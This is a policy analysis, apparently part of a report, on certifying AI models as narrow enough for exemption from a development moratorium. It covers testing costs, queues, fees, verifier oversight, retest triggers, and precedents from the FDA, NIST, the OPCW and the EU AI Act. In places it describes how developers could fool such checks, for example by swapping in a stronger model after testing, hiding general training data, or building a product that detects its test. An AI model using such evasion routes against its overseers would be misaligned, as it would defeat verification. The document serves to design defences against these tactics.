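In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that states could eventually check each other's AI work confidentially, but find that many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attack. The personnel-based methods they describe, such as interviews and whistleblower protection, need little new technology. For the next few years, visits to the developer's premises look like the more realistic basis for certificates.

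### Published scientific models

These difficulties mostly disappear when a developer publishes the weights. The Arc Institute has published the weights of Evo 2, so any laboratory with enough chips can fine-tune it, probe it and build untrained copies. Breslow and colleagues needed no special agreement to discover that it can solve bit-string puzzles. Outsiders can usually only query a closed commercial model, and perhaps fine-tune it in limited ways, so a mistake by the official testers could go unnoticed for years.

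Open testing starts only after publication, which is too late to decide whether a model should get a certificate. A developer could publish a smaller version first and invite outsiders to try to broaden its abilities. The 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 solved the puzzles about as well as the 40-billion-parameter one, so testing a small version can reveal some unwanted abilities with less compute. But transfer tends to increase with model size, so finding no unwanted abilities in the small model would not show that the large one lacks them.

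### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

A developer could submit a weak model for testing and then use a stronger one. If the testers record a hash of the weights they examined, an inspector can later hash the weights on the developer's machines and compare the two. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure hardware could confirm that the developer is running the same weights and code that were tested. However, any change to the weights changes the hash, and developers often store weights in a coarser format to make a model cheaper to run, which may hardly affect its abilities. The authority would have to certify each format or add a looser check.

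Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures to check whether the working service behaves like the certified copy. The tester sends both the same inputs and compares the outputs. This is easy for a weather model that gives almost the same forecast each time from the same starting state. A language model may choose its words at random, so the tester has to compare probabilities or many repeated answers. Some inputs should come from outside the declared field, because a developer could add programming ability without noticeably changing a model's answers about chemistry.

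A service may also send different requests to different models. If 300 answers all match the expected model's, the tester can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of requests go to another model, with 95% confidence by the rule of three. Even that assumes the service cannot tell the tester's requests from a customer's.

The authority may also want to confirm that the certified weights came from the training data the developer declared. The developer could record hashes of its checkpoints during training, and a tester could then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and check whether each leads from one checkpoint to the next. If the developer secretly added general text to 50 of 1,000 stretches, repeating 60 would find at least one of the 50 about 95% of the time and would use 6% of the training computation. If all the text were in five stretches, the same check would find it only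 about a quarter of the time. The repeated run will not match the original exactly, because AI chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. Baker and colleagues also list data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

Even a perfect match does not rule out that the developer has another, undeclared model. To find one, the authority would have to account for the developer's chips and how they were used, and give employees a safe way to report what is missing from the records.

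## Cost and throughput

No authority yet certifies models as narrow, so the price of a certificate has to be estimated from the costs of the work involved. Testers must run the model, fine-tune it, build adapters, collect human results for comparison, hire experts and maintain secure premises. Most published figures are for language models, and some are a poor guide to the cost of testing a scientific model.

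### Running the tests

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models as agents on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. On average, evaluating an agent on one benchmark cost $13 for scientific data analysis and more than $450 for web browsing. The harness also had a large effect on cost. On the browsing tasks, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

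Running 6,000 tasks (300 in each of 20 outside fields) at $1.84 each would cost about $11,000. Drawing out a model's best performance can cost far more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles at high effort. At that price, 300 tasks would cost about $900,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the best available language model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The estimate of the rise is uncertain because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. Positive controls need only a known level of ability, so an authority benefits from the falling cost when it runs them. It faces the rising cost when an applicant's system contains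 a frontier language model.

Researchers disagree about how the cost of running agents on long tasks is changing. Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data and concluded that there was moderate evidence that agents' hourly costs were rising exponentially. Redwood Research replied that agents' costs had not risen relative to the cost of human labour. It found that time horizons still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, which would be $25 for an eight-hour task at $100 an hour. But it accepts that more spending might lengthen the horizons, so a tester looking for a model's limits could not rely on such a low cap.

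These figures are a poor guide to the cost of testing a DNA or weather model, which does not write out long chains of reasoning or browse the web. Running 6,000 short tasks on such a model should be cheap. Fine-tuning and adapters are likely to cost much more.

### Fine-tuning, labour and premises

Epoch AI puts the cost of a training run of 10^24 FLOP in the high millions of dollars. If such a run costs $8 million, an adaptation budget of 10^22 FLOP costs about $80,000. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* gives a similar figure. It used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP and 34 chip-hours. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or $81,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

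The comparison networks need the same training as the candidate. With two untrained copies and one deliberately broadened copy, the bill rises to $320,000.

Labour is the main expense in building adapters. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built a shared harness. If adapters for 20 outside fields each took that long, they would use 20 of the 24 person-weeks that a team of four has in six weeks. The authority would therefore need to reuse adapters. An adapter that encodes contracts as nucleotides could work for many DNA models, but AlphaFold 3 would need a different one.

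Human results help grade the difficulty of tasks. In *Contractor Software Engineers*, METR offered skilled engineers $100 an hour to attempt its tasks, with bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, or about one usable result per 1.6 attempts. If an attempt takes two hours, a usable result would cost about $320 before bonuses, and one for each of 6,000 tasks would cost about $1.9 million. Recruiting fewer or less suitable people to save money would weaken the comparison, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines already need more rigour and transparency.

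The authority can use the same human results for all applicants. The table is based on 200 applications a year, a cost of $5,000 per person-week and secure premises that cost $5 million a year.

| Part | Basis | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10^22 FLOP for each of four networks | $320,000 |
| Expert labour, including adapters | Four people for six weeks | $120,000 |
| Secure premises | $5 million a year, shared | $25,000 |
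| Running the tests | 6,000 tasks at $1.84 | $11,000 |
| Human results | $1.9 million a year, shared | $10,000 |
| Total | | $486,000 |

The total is only a rough guide. Each extra comparison network adds $80,000, and the cost of running the tests could be almost zero for a small scientific model or exceed all the other costs for an agent.

### How many developers would apply

Epoch AI found 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. The newest models it names date from early 2026, so the count covers about a year and a half, or roughly 800 models a year. The research institute RAND Europe, working with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 AI tools for biology across 76 countries (Zakaria, 2026, in *Global Risk Index*).

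The similar totals do not confirm each other, because Epoch AI adapted its categories from RAND's and counted only recent releases. Both searches also miss models that companies keep private, and neither covers weather, materials or other sciences.

A compute floor, below which developers need no certificate, would greatly reduce the number of applicants. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small share of the models it lists, and those estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The table assumes that models are spread evenly over those seven powers of ten and that each application takes one team six weeks.

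| Compute floor | Biology models above it each year | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 100 |
| 10^22 FLOP | about 230 | 29 |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 115 | 15 |
| 10^24 FLOP | a few | 1 |

The actual number of models above each floor is probably lower, because most of the models Epoch AI found have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters would have to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP.

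A floor of 10^22 FLOP would match the draft treaties, which require no approval for smaller runs. A former US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that compute may be a poor proxy for the risk of such tools. A small biological model may therefore be dangerous, but it does not need an exemption if the moratorium already permits it.

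### Teams and queues

Suppose the authority receives 200 applications a year from all the sciences, and each takes six team-weeks. A team that works 48 weeks a year can complete eight applications, so the authority needs 25 teams.

But 25 teams would have no spare time. Applications arrive irregularly and some take longer than expected. A team that is idle one week cannot use that time later, so delays accumulate.

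A simple queueing model shows how sharply. It has one server, random arrivals and random service times. If the server can complete μ applications a month and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to completion is:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

An authority with 15 teams can complete 120 applications a year, or 10 a month.

| Arrivals per month | Share of capacity used | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
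|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 months | 99 |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals raises the workload by 19% but quadruples the average time per application. The model treats the whole authority as one fast server, so it leaves out most of the six weeks that a team spends on each application. Several teams working in parallel also handle random variation better than one server does. But waiting times still rise steeply near full capacity, and if arrivals exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing.

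The authority would need 32 teams instead of 25 to handle 200 applications a year while using only 80% of its capacity, and the seven extra teams would look wasteful in a quiet month.

The start of a moratorium would be harder still, because developers with projects under way would all apply at once. If 100 applications arrived on the first day and 8 more came each month, an authority that completed 10 a month would take 50 months to clear the backlog.

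### Ways to save team-weeks

A quick first screen can catch obvious general models, but it saves little work if nearly all applicants are narrow. It saves more if it also identifies models that need only a short test, such as small models with verified training data and no text. Suppose the screen takes one team half a week per applicant. If 120 of the 200 applicants then take a two-week test and the other 80 take the remaining five and a half weeks of the full test, the total is 780 team-weeks, which 17 teams could handle. Giving the full test to 12 of the 120, chosen at random, would show whether the screen was missing general models, but it would require one more team.

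RAND plans something similar for biological risk. Its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that RAND earlier assessed 57 leading tools in depth and marked 13 as high concern and 15 for case-by-case follow-up. The planned observatory would use a language model to read technical descriptions and select tools for expert review. A description cannot show what a model would learn from fine-tuning, so screening for narrowness would also require running the model.

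Testers can also use an adaptive test, which gives a harder task after a success and an easier one after a failure. With ten levels of difficulty, four tasks are enough to find the highest level a model reaches, provided luck doesn't affect the results. But this assumes that a model that fails an easy task will also fail harder ones, which may be false for specialised models, as it was for the letter-series programs. The authority should therefore include a few tasks at every level.

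The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method in the 1940s for stopping a test as soon as the evidence is sufficient. The tester compares two hypotheses, for example that a model solves 1% of the tasks in an outside field (narrow enough) or 5% (too capable). The tester keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are under the second hypothesis compared with the first:

- each success multiplies the ratio by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5
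- each failure multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96

If both error rates are set at 5%, the tester stops testing when the ratio reaches 19, and refuses the model, or when it falls to 1/19, and passes the model. A model that fails every task passes after 72 tasks, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 181. A model that can solve half the tasks is refused after about four, because two early successes raise the ratio to 25.

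This method reduces the number of tasks, but tasks are a small part of the cost for most models. It would save more if testers also stopped fine-tuning once a model had clearly failed in one field. They should not stop elicitation just because a model keeps failing, so they should start the sequential test only after settling on an encoding, an adapter and a training method.

One certificate for a family of models could avoid much repeated work. Of the models Epoch AI found, 253 were fine-tuned from an existing model, 58 of them from ESM-2, a family of protein models. The authority could test the base model fully and let its certificate cover later versions trained only on declared protein data, up to a compute limit. Inspectors would check the new data and run a short test. For a family in several sizes, such as Evo 2, they should fully test the largest model, because transfer tends to grow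 with size.

### Fees and backlogs in other fields

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges medical-device companies according to the type of review. The 510(k) route is for devices similar to one already on the market, De Novo is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the fees for the year that began in October 2026.

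| Review | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days |

The target times are less reliable because they come from *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*, an unofficial summary whose fee figures do not match the FDA's. The fees exclude what companies spend on producing evidence. The standard 510(k) fee was $12,745 in the 2022 financial year, according to FDA records, so it has more than doubled in five years.

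In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies certify medical devices and set their own fees, so there is no single price to compare. In 2023 the EU postponed deadlines for certifying many older devices under its new rules to 2027 and 2028, partly because the notified bodies lacked capacity.

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), the US programme for validating the parts of a product that encrypt data, has had a severe backlog. Private laboratories test these modules, and reviewers at the CMVP, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps run, check the laboratories' reports. NIST charges a basic fee for each new module and a further fee if the report's complexity or quality makes the review take longer. In the 2018 financial year, the basic fee was $6,000 to $8,000, depending on the module's security level. ABI Research's *The State of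 PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process, including laboratories and consultants, can cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months, though the queue has since shortened.

Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed validation under the newest standard by February 2024, and that the programme decided to grant provisional validations to modules submitted before 2024. Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, estimates that the programme had 236 modules in process and about 15 staff in September 2025. An Amazon module tracked in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* waited 329 days for a review that lasted 25 days.

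The programme then introduced shorter, focused reviews for some simpler modules, which Lawlor said were meant to clear the queue by mid-2026. By 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules. Only 13 were awaiting review, nine of them for less than a month, and about 50 were with laboratories that had to answer reviewers' comments. Validation can still take a long time even when the queue is short. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported an average of 348 days for a recent set of 30 validations.

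Provisional approval would be a dangerous way for an AI authority to shorten its queue. NIST can withdraw a provisional validation if a later review finds a fault, but a developer with a provisional exemption could train a model and perhaps publish it before the later review, and withdrawing the exemption would not undo that. The authority would do better to limit applications or hire more testers.

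### Who pays

At $486,000 each, 200 certifications a year would cost about $97 million. For comparison, the FDA's base revenue target for device fees is about $418 million for the 2027 financial year, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Charging applicants the full cost has precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) has to recover about 100% of its annual budget through fees, apart from some excluded amounts, and has added fixed caps to make the fees predictable. Full-cost fees suit an industry with a few large applicants. But Epoch AI found that universities produce the vast majority of published biology models, and they would find such fees much harder to pay.

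The adaptation budget is at least 10^22 FLOP for a model of any size, so the cost of certification hardly falls as the model gets smaller.

| Training run | Approximate training cost | Cost of certification as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $8 million | 6% |
| 10^23 FLOP | $800,000 | 61% |
| 10^22 FLOP | $80,000 | 608% |

Even with a discount like the FDA's, which cuts small companies' fees to a quarter, a university would pay about $120,000. Many laboratories would keep their models below the compute floor rather than apply, and companies would get most of the exemptions. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some academic groups already can't afford benchmarks.

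A fee based on training compute would be fairer than a flat fee. At 5% of the training cost, the developer of a 10^24 FLOP model would pay $400,000 and the developer of a 10^22 FLOP model would pay $4,000. Governments or a levy on large AI companies would have to cover the rest of the testing cost. A small fee is still useful because free applications would attract developers with little chance of passing and lengthen the queue for everyone.

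The fee should go to the authority, which would choose and pay the tester. A testing company that depended on developers for its income would have a reason to judge their models narrow. University groups that only fine-tune a certified base model could use that model's family certificate, so the subsidy could go mainly to university groups that train models from scratch.

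## Certification procedures in other fields and in AI law

The authority has to decide who signs a certificate and how long it stays valid. Other industries have long experience with both questions. They call checking a product against stated requirements "conformity assessment", and its forms differ mainly in who does the checking.

| Form | Who decides | Existing example | Possible use for narrow models |
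|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The maker | Most toys sold in the EU | Small changes to a certified model |
| Third-party certification | An independent body that an accreditor has approved | Riskier medical devices in the EU | Running the tests |
| State approval | A government agency | Aircraft designs | Granting or refusing the certificate |
| Joint inspection | Laboratories that several states accept | Samples from chemical-weapons inspections | Models built by rival states |

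An exemption from a moratorium probably needs a state decision based on tests by accredited laboratories. Self-declaration works where a regulator can later take a bad product off the market, but a regulator can't withdraw a model's parameters once they are published. Independent testing alone is not enough, because a product built to detect the test will pass no matter who runs it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

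Any of these forms needs a requirement to check against. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because its technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, says that late standards and late national assessment frameworks made compliance more burdensome than expected. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 and those embedded in products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). As a stopgap, some bodies that already certify other products may assess high-risk AI for 18 months. There is no accepted standard for narrowness, so a moratorium that relied on accredited testers from its first day would face the same delay.

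### Self-declared exemptions in the EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is on a list, which includes judging whether a person is creditworthy. Article 6(3), reproduced with the 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

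- it is intended to perform a narrow procedural task
- it is intended to improve the result of work a person has already completed
- it looks for patterns in earlier decisions and is not meant to replace or influence them without proper human review
- it prepares for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

A system that profiles people can never qualify.

The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. Under Article 6(4), it must write down its reasoning before putting the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. The European Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but the Council and Parliament kept a simplified version after the EU's data protection bodies objected, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The duties that the exemption removes do not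 apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how honestly providers use it.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act concerns what a system is intended to do, so it has little in common with a moratorium's narrow exemption beyond the word "narrow". A bank could put a general language model inside a program that only files loan documents and truthfully declare that the system performs a narrow procedural task. The EU can tolerate this because the Act regulates the filing, but a moratorium applies to the model itself.

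Article 6's amendment procedure would suit an exemption better. The Commission may add a condition if concrete and reliable evidence shows that the list covers harmless systems. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that the condition weakens protection. An AI authority could likewise have discretion to widen the exemption and a duty to close loopholes.

### How a model escapes the general-purpose rules

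The EU comes closer to judging narrowness when it decides which models are general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They make an exception for models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

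The guidelines give examples trained with 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as the draft treaties' cap. The presumption covers a model that transcribes speech, because it generates text, but not a weather model, which produces no language. The transcription model is still excluded if transcription is all it can do well, but the guidelines do not explain how a provider would show this. The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", and says only that it may consider benchmarks in future.

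They also judge a model by what it can already do, without considering what it could learn from further training. A transcription model of that size has learned a lot about which words follow which, so modest fine-tuning might enable it to do other language tasks. If the EU exempts such a model by mistake, the provider escapes some duties on documentation and copyright. Under a moratorium, the same mistake would grant the narrow exemption to a model that shouldn't have it.

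### Arguing against a presumption of risk

Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider argue that its model is an exception. Together with the guidelines, it sets out a procedure that an exemption authority could largely copy:

1. The provider estimates the computation before its main training run starts. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line.
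2. It may send arguments with the notification, supported by benchmark results, which can be forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's design, the amount and processing of its training data, and the tools it is expected to use.
3. The Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before a rejection, the provider sees a draft and can reply. The final decision gives reasons.
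4. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider must notify it again of any substantial change in the facts. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers its arguments. Safeguards do not count as grounds for an exception, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks. This matches the difference between an inability argument and a control argument. However, EU law does not treat safeguards consistently. The Omnibus also banned some systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of people without consent, but it exempts those with adequate technical safeguards.

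It is unclear whether any provider has used Article 52 in this way. The article requires a public list of models with systemic risk but not of models the Commission has exempted, so a successful argument could go unnoticed. An exemption authority should publish both its certificates and its refusals.

Until recently the Commission would have depended heavily on what providers chose to send. Since 2 August 2026 it can obtain access to models for evaluation and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has also consulted on rules for selecting the independent experts who would help with evaluations.

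Article 52 is still a poor guide to deciding whether a model qualifies for an exemption. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. A provider could therefore avoid classification with a broad model that is somewhat behind the leaders, and the level of capability allowed without classification grows each year. The provider can also keep training while it waits for a decision. A moratorium would need a fixed capability level and a decision before the training run.

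### Comparison with an approved product

The FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices relies on comparison instead of a fixed level. A company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device.

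This saves work when a new product is a small variation on an old one, but small differences can accumulate along the chain. DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with metal surfaces that rub against each other, reached US patients through 510(k). The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery.

A chain of certified models could drift in the same way. Suppose a rule accepts any protein model that solves at most 5 percentage points more of a set of programming tasks than a certified predecessor. The first model solves none, and each successor solves 4 points more than the last. All of them pass, and the tenth successor solves 40% of the tasks. If the authority always compared applicants with the first model, the second successor would fail because it solves 8 points more.

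Developers would also choose their own predicates, and they would have a strong incentive to choose the broadest certified model. If one general model were certified by mistake, a series of others could then qualify by comparison with it. In the US, recalling a predicate device does not by itself cancel the clearances that relied on it. An AI authority should record which certificates depend on which others, so that when one turns out to be wrong, it can reopen all those that relied on it.

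Comparison with a certified model is reasonable for a smaller version of that model, or one fine-tuned on more data from the declared field, provided that the authority always uses the original as the reference. For other models, the medical device precedent is weak because equivalence between devices concerns one intended use. A hip implant cannot be retrained for a different use, but two models that predict protein shapes equally well may differ greatly in how quickly they learn to write software.

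### Laboratories that rival states accept

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects states under the Chemical Weapons Convention, needs laboratories whose results hostile governments will believe. It designates laboratories in its member states based on regular proficiency tests. In each test, the laboratories receive samples whose contents they don't know and must identify the relevant chemicals. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't in the sample.

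In a real case, inspectors split the sample and send portions to at least two designated laboratories, along with control samples. The inspected state may keep a portion. No government has to trust a single foreign laboratory, and a laboratory that lied would risk being contradicted by another.

An AI authority could set a similar proficiency test by sending each laboratory a mixture of narrow models and models it had secretly broadened, and asking which were which. The test would need many broadened models. A laboratory that finds all of 10 broadened models has shown, with 95% confidence, only that it would find at least about 74% of such models. To show 95%, it would have to find 59 out of 59. At $80,000 of fine-tuning each, those 59 models would cost about $4.7 million, but every laboratory could take the same test and the authority could combine results from several years.

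Splitting a sample is easier with models, because two copies can be identical and a hash can be used to prove it. How testing by two laboratories affects errors depends on how the authority combines their results. Suppose each laboratory catches 90% of general models and wrongly fails 5% of narrow ones, and a model must pass at both. If the laboratories' mistakes are independent, the share of general models that wrongly pass falls from 10% to 1%, while the share of narrow models that wrongly fail rises from 5% to almost 10%. Two laboratories that use the same adapters will make many of the same mistakes, so the reduction in wrong passes would be smaller. Laboratories in rival states might make more independent mistakes than those in allied states, because they are less likely to share methods.

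Testing a model for narrowness differs from chemical analysis in several ways. A chemist looks for a substance that is present and can match it against a known reference. A narrowness laboratory has to report that abilities are absent, and its report is only as reliable as its methods for eliciting them. Laboratories also have to be scored differently. Chemical inspectors penalize false alarms severely because one could lead to a state being accused of a grave crime, but an exemption authority has more to fear from missed abilities. A copy of a model's weights also gives a rival the whole model, while part of a chemical sample reveals very little, so the laboratories would probably have to work on guarded machines in the developer's own country.

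Split testing also covers only the models that a state declares. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, and the methods they describe are meant to find work that uses thousands of chips for months. At the speed of the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*, a run of 10^23 FLOP would occupy 1,000 chips for about 11 days. Many runs in the treaties' monitored band would therefore be too small for those methods to find.

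### Who checks the testers

Most countries have an accreditation body that examines testing laboratories' staff, equipment and procedures, and re-examines them later. Accreditation shows that a laboratory follows its methods competently. This is usually enough in an established field such as chemistry, where the methods are known to work. Nobody has yet shown that any method reliably detects breadth in a protein model, so accreditors would need the proficiency test as well.

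A US proposal from June 2026 has the most detailed rules for overseeing testers of AI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by two members of the House of Representatives, would have a federal centre license independent verification organisations. AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with over 10^26 operations would have to hire one of these organisations at least every six months.

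The draft exempts narrow models by definition. It covers only models that meet all three of its conditions: they are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A protein model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be outside the law without any test. As with any rule that relies on declared purpose, a developer of a broader model might also argue that it had not "designed" the model for generality.

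To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its benchmarks and methods. The centre's director must revoke the licence if, among other things:

- the organisation loses its independence or materially fails to follow its plan
- models it verified turn out not to have achieved acceptable levels of risk mitigation
- technology moves on and makes its methods obsolete.

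Revoking a licence for obsolete methods is unusual, and it is valuable because an honest, careful tester can still use outdated elicitation methods. The draft's main gap is that its listed requirements for a licence don't include a blind test on models with known abilities, though the director could add one.

Obernolte and Trahan also protect the verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they have audited, unless somebody proves wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without this protection, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, because one catastrophe would bankrupt them. But the protection makes losing their licence the main penalty for carelessness.

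The draft lets developers choose their own verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest that disclosure rules only partly address. Suppose five laboratories hold licences. Four catch 95% of general models and the fifth catches 50%. If 20 general models apply and the authority assigns laboratories at random, about 3 will pass. If developers choose, all 20 may go to the weakest laboratory, and about 10 will pass. This is a further reason for the authority to choose the tester as well as pay it. The draft also lets the director order a further audit to reproduce earlier findings, and an exemption authority could do the same for a random share of certificates.

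The federal centre would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for all its work, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office. The bill would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. Its auditing rules would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier, so there might be only four or five rounds of audits before the rules expired.

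### Changes that trigger a retest

A certificate describes a model at one moment, but most developers keep training their models after that. The EU uses a share of training computation to decide when somebody else's modification creates a new model. A company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains.

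That threshold would be far too high for a narrow exemption. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a third of the training compute is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 33 times the adaptation budget that testers would have used. As a share of the original training compute, the threshold is also about 600 times the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. The rule is meant to spare small companies from duties that suit large developers, and it does this well.

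The rule also allows a model to receive a lot of further training in steps without anyone crossing the threshold. If five owners in turn each add 30% of the original training and count only their own work, the added training totals one and a half times the original, yet no owner exceeds the limit. The threshold never applies to the original provider, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, because the EU counts that provider's later training as part of the same model's life. For an exemption, the original developer's later training matters most, since that developer has the most skill and the best equipment for broadening the model. The authority should add up all training since the last full test, whoever did it.

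Retesting after every small update would create a backlog at the authority. US law has a way to avoid this for medical devices, including those that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

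A plan for Evo 2 might allow its developer to add newly sequenced genomes, using at most 0.5% of the original computation in total. After each update, the model would be tested again on the bit-string puzzles and a short set of outside tasks, and any result above an agreed limit would suspend the plan. The medical version relies on manufacturers to run their own checks. If Evo 2's developer ran the outside tasks, it would learn which ones its model was close to failing or passing and could train against them, so the authority should run those tasks itself.

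| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New data from the declared field, within an approved plan | Short test |
| Training on general text or on data from another field | Full retest, with permission before the training starts |
| Total later training above 1% of the original, or 10^22 FLOP if that is lower | Full retest |
| A new design | New application |
| New tools or a new harness | Review of the system certificate |
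| A decision to publish the weights | Retest with a larger adaptation budget |

The second row matters more than the third because a few billion tokens of ordinary text might broaden a model more than a few hundred billion extra tokens of DNA.

### Expiry dates

Some certificates should expire even if the model never changes, because methods of adapting it improve. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 limits certificates for high-risk systems to four or five years, depending on the type of system. Those periods suit products that wear out or fall behind current standards. For a narrow model, the authority could calculate the period from how quickly adaptation comes to require fewer resources.

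Suppose the certificate must support the claim that nobody can broaden the model with 10^22 FLOP. If fine-tuning became three times as efficient each year, the historical trend Scher and colleagues cite for training in general, then 10^22 FLOP a year from now would achieve what 3 × 10^22 FLOP achieves today. To support the claim for a full year, the testers would have to use 3 × 10^22 FLOP now. The table assumes the earlier price of $80,000 per 10^22 FLOP and that each test uses four networks.

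| Certificate lasts | Adaptation budget needed now | Fine-tuning cost | Cost per year of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | $960,000 | $960,000 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^22 | $2.9 million | $1.4 million |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^23 | $8.6 million | $2.9 million |
| 4 years | 8.1 × 10^23 | $26 million | $6.5 million |

Annual renewal requires the least fine-tuning of the options here, because the amount needed grows exponentially with the length of the certificate. Even a one-year certificate would require three times as much fine-tuning as the earlier estimate, which did not account for future progress.

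The trend may not apply to fine-tuning, and a moratorium that restricted research would slow it. The calculation also concerns a model's final skill. A pass mark based instead on the candidate's lead over an untrained copy should go out of date more slowly, so certificates could be valid for longer. An authority might reasonably start with certificates valid for one or two years and lengthen the period if renewals rarely changed the result.

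### Recall when better elicitation appears

Progress can also come suddenly, as when GPT-4 Turbo improved with a new harness, and a certificate can then become wrong long before it expires. The authority therefore needs a way to reopen certificates early.

In Obernolte and Trahan, a verifier that concludes from new information or newly emerged abilities that an earlier finding is no longer valid must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond and must, within 21 days of the report, describe what it has done. In the EU, an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can start a similar process, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*.

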